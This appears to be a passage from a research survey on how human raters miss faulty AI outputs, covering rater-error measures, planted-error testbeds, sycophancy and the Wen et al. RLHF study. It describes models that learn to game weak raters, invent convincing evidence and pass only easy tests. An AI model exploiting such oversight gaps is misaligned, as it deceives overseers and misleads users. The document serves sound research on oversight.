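Researchers can put raters at a disadvantage by choosing people who lack the relevant knowledge or by limiting what knowledgeable people can see and do. A time limit is easy to impose, but rushed experts may miss different problems than laypeople do. A lawyer with five minutes might never reach clause 31 of a lease, while a layperson with all day might read it and not realise that it overrides clause 14.

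*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is a recent example of this design. A user with limited knowledge of software development works with a model on a requirements document for a program, and an expert who took no part in writing it evaluates the result. All such experiments show how raters err only on tasks that present-day experts can judge. We need a separate argument to conclude that raters would err in similar ways on tasks that no expert can judge.

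### Comparing the candidate measures

Suppose a model under heavy optimisation has answered 200 questions about leases. Lawyers call 120 answers sound, 50 flawed and 30 egregious. Ordinary raters have scored the same answers from 1 to 7, and a score of 5 or more counts as approval.

| Rating | Answers | Sound | Flawed | Egregious | Share egregious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 18% |
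| 5 or 6 | 104 | 69 | 26 | 9 | 9% |
| 3 or 4 | 31 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 23% |
| 1 or 2 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 33% |

The raters approve 18 of the 30 egregious answers and 136 of the other 170. These results look quite different depending on the measure, especially when compared with those of hypothetical raters who approve everything unread.

| Measure | These raters | Raters who approve everything |
|---|---|---|
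| Average agreement with the lawyers on which answers are egregious | 74% | 85% |
| False positive rate (approved share of all flawed or egregious answers) | 67.5% | 100% |
| Egregious approval rate (approved share of egregious answers) | 60% | 100% |
| Share of approved answers that are egregious | 11.7% | 15% |

Average agreement is the worst of these measures because it favours raters who don't read the answers. Their correct ratings of the 170 answers that aren't egregious outweigh their wrong ratings of the 30 that are. The false positive rate avoids this problem but counts the 50 flawed answers the same as the 30 egregious ones.

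The egregious approval rate of 60% measures how well these raters catch egregious answers, and it doesn't depend directly on how often the model produces them. A developer who trains on approved answers would also want to know what share of them are egregious. Here that share is 11.7%, not much lower than the 15% among all answers. It depends on the model as well as the raters. If only 1% of the model's answers were egregious and the raters were just as careful, the share would be about 0.75%. A study should report both figures, because the share can be low even with careless raters if the model rarely produces egregious answers.

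The most literal measure of severity is the lowest true quality among answers rated above some threshold. If the lawyers also gave each answer a mark out of 100, one could report the lowest mark among answers rated 6 or 7. But this number depends on a single answer and perhaps on one lawyer's inconsistent marking. Adding answers to the sample can also lower the number but never raise it, and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare, very bad answer. The average mark of the worst tenth of highly rated answers is more stable.

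Unlike these summary figures, the breakdown by rating in the first table shows that answers with the top mark are egregious twice as often as those rated 5 or 6. We would expect such a rise if training for ratings favours polished but terrible answers. With so few answers, though, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. It would help to check answers from the same model without optimisation, since the same pattern there would mean that optimisation was not the cause.

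### Measuring the effect of an explanation

A high egregious approval rate doesn't show what persuaded the raters. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, try to isolate the effect of an answer's accompanying explanation. They define *error verifiability* as how much the explanation helps a rater tell whether the answer is correct.

Zhu and colleagues compare a verdict on the answer alone with a verdict on the answer and explanation together. They sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the verdict on the answer alone is right. In each group, they calculate how often raters who see the explanation reach the correct verdict, then average the four results with equal weight. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only 0.5 on this balanced measure, the same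 as random guessing, because the two groups of wrong answers count for half of the total.

Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates competition mathematics problems with model-written answers. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The drop is too small to mean much with so few people, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

The rest of the study uses AI judges, whose verdicts agree only moderately with the students'. One test used Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on school mathematics. Of its wrong answers that had looked right on their own, the judges caught 72% when the model had learned only from example answers, and 60% after it had also trained on preference comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong explanations sound more convincing. They also find that more accurate models tend to score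 lower on the measure. Part of this pattern could arise even if the explanations became no more convincing, because an improving model stops making its easiest mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

The measure doesn't capture severity because it classifies every answer as simply right or wrong. A researcher could adapt it by limiting its two groups of wrong answers to egregious ones. That would show whether explanations make raters more likely to reject such answers or to accept them.

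### Luck and small numbers

Some outputs get top marks because a rater was tired or generous that day. If a researcher collects the highest-rated outputs and shows them to experts, some of the terrible ones will be there by luck, and their ratings will overstate how convincing they are. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the top item in a noisy ranking probably owes its place partly to luck.

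The same problem affects language model leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a ranking of 173 entries on 500 software tasks. They estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 percentage points too high. Bad candidates can gain much more from luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers changes that make an AI system one unit worse, when the typical measurement error is also one unit. If a developer accepts such changes only when they appear to help, the accepted ones will look about half a unit better than no change, on average.

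The remedy is to have raters who took no part in the selection score the top-rated outputs again. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to check their corrections, ranking the models on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other. New ratings remove the effect of luck but not the systematic error, since new raters will tend to be fooled by the same tricks.

Fresh raters can show what kind of error the original raters made. If the original raters approved 18 of 30 egregiously bad answers, the egregious approval rate is 60%. That could mean that each answer fools 60% of raters, or that 18 answers fool everyone and 12 fool nobody. When fresh raters score the 18 approved answers, they will approve about 11 in the first case and all 18 in the second. Only answers that keep fooling new raters look like a pattern a model could learn to rely on.

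Fresh ratings are just as important when comparing levels of optimisation pressure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems of identical quality that each make several attempts and report the best score. If the same data is used to select the best attempt and to score it, the system with more attempts looks better in 71% to 88% of comparisons. Similarly, the best of 100 answers will tend to get higher ratings than the best of five from the raters who chose them, even if it is no better. The experts' grades need checking too, because an unusually strict expert may have graded the answer with the lowest grade.

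A study may also find no egregious outputs among the highly rated ones. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 300 thus rules out only rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, none of the 25 flagged answers turned out to be a false alarm, so the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 12%.

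If a sample of 300 approved outputs includes no egregious ones, then at most about 1% of approved outputs are egregious. The share of egregious outputs that raters would approve could be higher. If raters saw only 30 egregious outputs and rejected them all, their true approval rate for egregious outputs could still be almost 10%.

### What makes a setting realistic

Results from an experiment apply to real training only to the extent that the experiment's raters and their working conditions resemble those used in training.

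Pay and time are the easiest conditions to copy, but experiments differ widely on both. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. For reading questions, they paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. A developer can't pay by accuracy for outputs whose quality nobody has established, so raters in an experiment with bonuses may be more careful than those in real training. But a three-minute limit will make raters seem too easy to fool if raters in real training take ten.

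A rater's expertise and tools determine which faults they can find. Wen and colleagues hired students with Python experience to judge programs and let them run the programs on their own test cases. In a pilot study, these students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. If the students had only been able to read the code, the same programs might have fooled more of them, but the result would have been weak evidence about raters who can run code.

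The mix of tasks and outputs should be realistic as well. Raters who see that half the outputs are rubbish will probably become suspicious, and raters who have approved fifty decent answers in a row may stop checking. A study can show egregious outputs at their natural rate, but then it needs a very large sample. It can instead include more of them and adjust the results to the natural rate afterwards, but the adjustment doesn't correct for any extra suspicion among raters.

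Training must also have given the model a fair chance to learn correct answers. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that Wen and colleagues' reading task failed this condition. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. Such a model can't earn rewards by being right, so it has little to learn except how to sound right. This makes it hard to tell how much ordinary training would have contributed to the rise in Wen and colleagues' false positive rate, from 41% to 65% with one reward model.

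Before hiring any raters, an experimenter should confirm that the model has the information it needs and that the training reward usually scores a good, correct answer above a convincing wrong one. If the wrong answer scores higher, the experimenter should explain why and say whether real raters would also prefer it.

### Planted errors and deliberate worst cases

A researcher can also look for the worst case by rewarding a model for outputs that raters approve and better-informed judges condemn. If the model learns to produce such outputs, the raters have a weakness and the model can exploit it. To measure how often ordinary training would lead to this, the researcher must also train a model without that incentive. Even if that model rarely exploits the raters, a more capable one might find weaknesses it missed.

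In the testbeds Anthropic proposes, researchers don't have to wait for a model to discover its raters' mistakes. They start with a reward that measures true quality and deliberately add systematic errors to it. They make sure the model understands the errors, for instance by describing some of them in its instructions. Then they train the model on the faulty reward, with or without a safeguard such as debate between AI systems or training only on cases where they are confident the reward is correct. Finally, they evaluate the model with the original, accurate reward.

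The design lets the researchers measure true quality exactly and fully control the errors. But the errors they plant may not be the ones people make, which limits what the results show about people. Telling the model about the errors creates a situation that may become common with very capable models, but it doesn't test whether a model would learn about the errors without help.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) plants errors in a similar way and adds a direct incentive to exploit them. It uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed, from 0 to 6.

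An artificial rater, also a short program, predicts this score, and the model trains on the prediction. A flawless rater computes the true score exactly. A negligent rater ignores two of the four bad words, like a person who misses problems in a document. A biased rater considers all four but gives two of them half their proper weight. In some training runs, the model also earned extra reward for fooling the rater, which means getting a higher score for its clue than a flawless rater would have given. The table shows averages over 4,096 new games.

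| Artificial rater | Extra reward for fooling it | True score | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | With or without | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | Without | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| Negligent | With | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | Without | 2.69 | 4.26 |
| Biased | With | 1.46 | 3.94 |

With ordinary training, the rater's negligence lowers the true score by about half a word per game, although the rater believes the model is doing much better than it is. With the extra reward, the true score falls by another full word, to 1.73, and the rater's score hardly moves. So the negligent rater's flaw allows much worse clues than ordinary training produces. When a search program with the same incentive picked the best clue from a set of random candidates, the true score was lower still, at 1.12, and the rater's score was 3.83.

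The study also tried two forms of AI assistance. In one, the model listed its clue's target words, and the rater only had to decide whether the guesser would pick them all. In the other, a second model also pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick first, which fully made up for the negligence. The true score was 2.95 without the extra reward and 2.87 with it. Neither form corrected the biased rater, who still made the final comparison between words and got it wrong. With the second form, the biased rater's model scored 2.60 without the extra reward and 2.40 with it.

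This setup is very different from people judging written answers, because the game has an exact score, the flaws are simple rules, and no person rated anything. A reader who commented on the study noted another feature that makes the game simpler. The score depends only on the bad word closest to the clue, so no objection can be more damaging than the true one. In a dispute about a lease, a second model could raise an impressive objection to a good answer, and a tired rater might believe it.

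## Experiments in which people rate outputs with known faults

The raters in the Codenames experiment were short programs, so the researchers knew their flaws. To find the flaws in human raters, researchers can show people outputs with known faults and see which outputs get good marks. In the experiments below, nobody trained a model on the ratings, so the results describe weaknesses that exist before a model learns to exploit them.

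A faulty output can get a good mark because the rater misses the fault, or because the rater notices it and doesn't much mind. The first problem calls for giving raters more time, knowledge or help, and the second for changing their instructions. With some of the experiments, it is possible to tell which problem occurred.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Paid online crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 outputs in each style themselves. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

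| Tone | Outputs that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Largest possible share of wrong outputs that crowd workers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowd workers marked was real, so the true shares may be lower. The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which contained the most, so a developer who chose a tone by these marks would have chosen the worst of the three. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 24.6% and 2.2%.

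Other crowd workers scored the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an output seemed, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That doesn't prove that tone caused the high scores, since good answers may also sound more assured. Comparing outputs written under different hidden instructions gives better evidence, and the effect there was smaller. Assertive outputs scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious outputs scored lowest, perhaps because the model refused about a quarter of the requests when told to sound cautious.

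Raters also seem to forgive some factual errors. In another part of the study, one group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of fault in 900 outputs and a separate group gave overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, even though someone in the first group had noticed them.

To check that people were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower than the one beside it more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although being misplaced doesn't make an answer false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impressions affect how they judge the details. If so, a good first impression could also lead raters to accept false statements as true.

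### Length, sources and style

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether raters prefer a wrong answer to a short or clumsy one. They asked GPT-4 for twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions and edited them by hand so that each had the intended faults. Then 377 crowd workers compared pairs of versions side by side and had to wait 20 seconds before choosing one or declaring a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

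Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every version starts at 1,000. A version rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, if a tie counts as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Rating from crowd workers | Rating from graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
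| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

One question asked how to deal with stress. The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Based on the crowd workers' ratings, such answers would be expected to beat correct answers half as long 58% of the time, compared with only 31% based on the graduates' ratings.

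Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Among the short answers, crowd workers rated correct ones 963 for accuracy and those with several major errors 955, which is nearly the same. So these raters had missed the errors or hadn't looked for them, rather than weighing them against the answer's length and forgiving them.

Carelessness could explain much of this. When people choose at random, every version's rating moves towards 1,000, and the crowd workers' ratings were much closer to 1,000 than the graduates'. But random choices favour neither side, so they are unlikely to explain why the long wrong answers were rated above the short correct ones. Whatever the reason for the verdicts, a developer who hired the same people would get the same ones as training data.

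Readers who know the subject also favour length. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed a tournament in which people forecast political and economic events and explained their reasoning. Other forecasters, who had already worked on the same questions, rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations without seeing the forecasts. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count) but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, and length had almost no relation to accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast after allowing for other features of the text, yet it hardly affected the ratings.

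The correlation of 0.07 understates these raters' skill. A well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck, so no judgement of the reasoning will predict single outcomes closely. An automatic score that Karvetski and colleagues built for the purpose reached only 0.23. When they averaged the ratings over ten or more explanations by the same forecaster, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40. In a second dataset with 42,809 explanations and different raters, the correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for human ratings and 0.16 for the automatic score.

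People wrote all of these explanations. Writing a long explanation takes a person some work, so its length is at least some evidence of effort. A language model can easily produce extra paragraphs, which would make length an even worse guide to the quality of its answers.

References can also mislead raters. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to find answers with more references more credible, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, so the study is closer to case notes than to a measurement. Its examples are still useful because the evaluators were academics who knew the experiment's purpose.

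A model can pick up many such features by imitating a better model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. About 70 crowd workers compared the best imitation with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

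One prompt asked how a family of machine-learning methods called actor-critic improves on an older method called REINFORCE. The imitation model gave an overview, listed four differences and closed with a summary, just as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate. For example, it described REINFORCE as having a separate critic for every action, but the standard version has no critic.

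The crowd workers had some reason to rate these models highly, because the imitations had become much better at following instructions. Gudibande and colleagues don't report how raters scored the actor-critic answer, or how many of the answers that raters liked were false. ChatGPT had itself learned from human ratings, so the imitations may have copied a style already fitted to what raters like.

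### Agreement with the user

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. Crowd workers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued for the misconception. Five workers judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was hard to recognise as false. Sharma and colleagues measured this difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true.

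The sycophantic answers in this test were unusually strong because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best one. The raters weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so when they chose wrongly, a persuasive argument had misled them, not the pleasure of hearing their own opinions confirmed.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public training data. They used GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

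Part of that preference for agreement may be justified, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes this into account in its re-analysis of the same dataset and two others. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The strongest preferences for validating answers often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters are right to reward agreement with a correct user, but a model trained on their ratings could still learn the simpler habit of agreeing with everyone.

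People may be less impartial when the advice is about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic advice also made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in an experiment with a hypothetical chat and by 10% in one with a live chat. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

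Advice about a quarrel between friends can't be checked against a correct answer the way an answer about a lease can. Less willingness to make amends is a bad result if the user was at fault, but it may be sensible if the other person behaved badly. So the high ratings are weaker evidence of error than a preference for a false statement would be.

Asking raters to look out for bias might not stop them from rewarding sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more, judged them less biased, became more certain of their own opinions and rated themselves as more intelligent. If raters mistake agreement for fairness, those who mark answers down for bias could favour sycophantic ones.

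### Reputation

Ratings can also depend on what people have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 participants each use one of six language models to create an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. Participants first read a page that described the model accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. Before using the model, those who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one.

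Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the actual model and not on its description. Changes in participants' impressions were not clearly related to the quality of their work, but were strongly related to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it.

Morabito and colleagues warn that preference data from users may measure expectations as much as ability. This warning applies when people know, or think they know, which model they are using, and matters less when raters compare unlabelled answers, as in the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Gudibande and colleagues. A model could still raise expectations within its answer, for example by describing how carefully it had checked everything, but Morabito and colleagues did not test that.

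### How often known faults pass

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides the best count of missed faults. Twelve people with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and recorded how much they agreed with each score. Dong and colleagues had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, so the faults were in the AI's assessments rather than in the videos. Twenty-six of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

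The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. The other 56% of responses to planted errors include neutral ones, so the experts did not endorse every error they failed to catch. They had been told that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that some errors were planted.

The experts caught larger errors more often. When the planted score was two points off on the five-point scale, they disagreed with it 29% of the time. This rose to 41% for three points and 55% for four, so they still missed nearly half of the largest errors the scale allows. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, though only nine of the planted scores were too generous.

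Such a catch rate is more useful when errors are common. In the analysis, 26 of 106 scores were wrong, so about 59% of the experts' objections would have been justified. If only one score in twenty were wrong and the experts behaved the same way, they would raise about four unfounded objections for every justified one. Reviewers whose objections are usually wrong may well stop raising them.

Dong and colleagues also came across a real error in one of the videos. A biology lesson said that DNA is copied during the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before the division begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts, working alone in the first round, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They were experts in teaching, not necessarily in biology, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge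 the point.

Programmers also accept some faulty answers in their own field. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones for 39% of programming questions, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. These two figures alone don't show how often the preferred answer was wrong, or how badly.

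In the last round of *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators had to look for errors in answers to prompts about things that did not exist. One prompt was a question about what a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education had changed. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. Oliveira and colleagues regard the list as misleading speculation, but none of the three evaluators reported it. The correct opening may have reassured them, or they may have read the list as helpful background.

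Raters can defend an answer they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and explain each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces.

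In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

This result is limited evidence about ordinary rating work, where nobody swaps the answers and the developer receives the rater's original choice. Some participants probably noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Many pairs may also have been close calls. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and people can easily lose track of a choice between two answers that seem about equally good. The experiment is stronger evidence about explanations.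 A developer who asks raters to justify their choices, to check that they read the answers, may receive a sensible justification for either answer.

### How serious the accepted faults were

Wu and Aji classed invented names and wrong numbers as minor factual errors, and false facts and bad advice as major ones. Crowd workers rated answers of about 100 words at 1,074 when they contained one minor error, 1,032 when they contained about three minor errors and 1,025 when they contained about three major ones. The crowd workers barely distinguished minor errors from major ones, whereas the graduates' ratings for the same three groups were 1,137, 1,024 and 892.

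Most of the other studies did not grade how serious each fault was, so the labels in the table below are rough judgements based on the studies' descriptions.

| Study | Fault | Seriousness | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Ten cups of coffee a day for stress, and similar advice | Egregious and obvious | Crowd workers preferred it to short correct answers; graduates did not |
| Gudibande and colleagues | A technical explanation that was wrong throughout | Egregious, but obvious only to specialists | Crowd workers liked the model's answers in general |
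| Dong and colleagues | DNA copying placed at the wrong stage | Serious in a biology lesson, hard to notice | All twelve experts accepted it |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Changes attributed to a charter that does not exist | Moderate, since the answer admitted this | No evaluator reported it |
| Hosking and colleagues | Any factual error | Anything from trivial to serious | Crowd workers missed most of them |
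| Cheng and colleagues | One-sided advice about a conflict | Open to dispute | Participants rated it higher |

The raters who had the least reason to read closely showed the clearest preference for egregious answers. Anyone paying attention would notice that the coffee advice was bad, and the graduates ranked such answers well below short correct ones. More careful raters missed faults that take knowledge to recognise. Those faults can still do harm, because a student who learns the wrong account of meiosis will give the wrong answer in an exam.

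Even the crowd workers did not give the egregious answers top marks. A rating of 1,025 is only slightly above the starting value, and full-length correct answers scored higher. To show that egregious work can score as highly as good work, an experiment would need faults that are both severe and hard to notice, such as false quotations late in a long legal memorandum whose earlier quotations are accurate. The actor-critic answer comes closest to meeting this requirement, but its individual rating is missing.

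### Why these rates are not a ceiling

The 44% catch rate does not measure how often experts would catch a trained model's errors. Dong and colleagues used only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself. They excluded any that required outside knowledge, because a fair test needs a clear answer. Training a model for high ratings does not exclude such errors, and it tends to leave behind ones like the error about meiosis, which did not lower a model's marks.

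A small change in the outputs can also make a large difference. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, one sentence of hidden instructions reduced the share of errors that crowd workers could have caught from 21% to 9%, and nobody had searched for the most effective wording. The experiments mostly vary one or two features at a time, whereas a trained model can combine an assertive tone with length, references and agreement. Raters might find such an answer even more convincing, or they might find it overdone and distrust it.

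The rates are not a minimum either. GPT-4 recommended ten cups of coffee because Wu and Aji had asked for major errors, and an ordinary model might almost never make such an error. Both groups of raters gave the full-length correct answer their highest rating, so a model that can write that answer would not get a higher rating for the false one. A false answer could get a higher rating when the model doesn't know the correct answer, or when the correct answer is short and disappointing and a longer, false one is easy to write.

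## The experiment on training with human feedback and the dispute over it

Experiments with planted faults show what raters miss, but not whether training for ratings would lead a model to those faults. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models and showing people outputs from before and after the training. They presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People approved more of the outputs produced after training, although these were hardly more often correct. In December 2025, three other researchers argued that flaws in the training setup had probably produced much of this effect.

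### Training the models

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles. The model received a text, a question and two possible answers, and had to pick an answer and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. Both models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small for a language model.

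Each model first learned from examples, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming. The resulting initial model served as the baseline. Wen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with one of three training rewards.

| Training run | Where the reward came from |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | A reward model trained on 8,525 examples from the reading task |
| Reading, general reward | A reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots |
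| Programming | The two easiest test cases for each problem |

The general reward is the closest to ordinary RLHF, because it comes from users' preferences between answers. The programming reward involves no ratings. It stands in for a rater who tries a program on a couple of simple inputs and approves it if it works on them.

### Judging the outputs

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 teachers, writers, editors and students through the freelancing site Upwork, and kept 35 after a practice round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 raters, removing people who were careless or who appeared to submit verdicts written by ChatGPT. The remaining raters were probably more careful than ordinary raters.

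The readers had the full passage beside the argument, but the three-minute limit didn't give them time to read it all. The programmers could run their own tests. Everyone could express doubt by choosing 75% confidence or "unsure" instead of full confidence.

Wen and colleagues used 250 questions from each dataset. They chose 200 of these so that the initial model and the trained model were either both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. With matched questions, the trained model's mistakes can't fool more people merely because it has stopped making the ones that are easy to spot. The match is even closer on the reading task, where each question has only two options, so when both models are wrong they give the same answer and differ only in how they argue for it. On the other 50 questions, one model was right and the other wrong. Wen and colleagues reweighted the results to estimate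 performance on the whole dataset.

### Higher approval without better answers

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three training runs, with little or no gain in correctness. The false positive rate rose more than approval did.

| Training run | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Raters who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
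| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Lang and colleagues regard this experiment as the empirical work closest to their theory of raters who see only part of what they judge. When every output is either right or wrong and raters are certain of their verdicts, the overestimation error in that theory is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. About half of the answers on the reading task were wrong, so this share rose from roughly 20% to 33% with the task-specific reward.

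A rater who tossed a coin would approve half of the wrong answers. Before the model's training, the raters did only slightly better than that. Afterwards they did clearly worse, so the arguments were misleading them, not just failing to help. Taking a majority vote of more raters might then make the judgments worse, as with any error that misleads most raters.

Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters made more errors on the trained model's output, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. For the two reading runs, chance alone would produce such an increase about three times in a thousand. For programming, the probability is 4.9%, just under the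 usual threshold of 5%, and is based on only ten people.

Readers also more often approved a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the faulty reward made the models more misleading or whether any reinforcement learning would. They trained models on R* itself, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's explanations remained unconvincing, so people often chose "unsure".

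### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Both the initial and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and supported this with quotations full of figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater agreed because of the statistics. Even if the statistics had been accurate, they wouldn't have supported the answer, because a gain for the British economy isn't income for publishers.

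The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the initial model's argument began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, and the rater noticed. The trained model's argument supported the same wrong option throughout. Its outputs also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which makes checking quotations against the passage less useful.

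Wrong programs from the trained model tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit such tests. A simpler explanation is that a model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests will get better at easy inputs, which raters in a hurry also choose. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about people.

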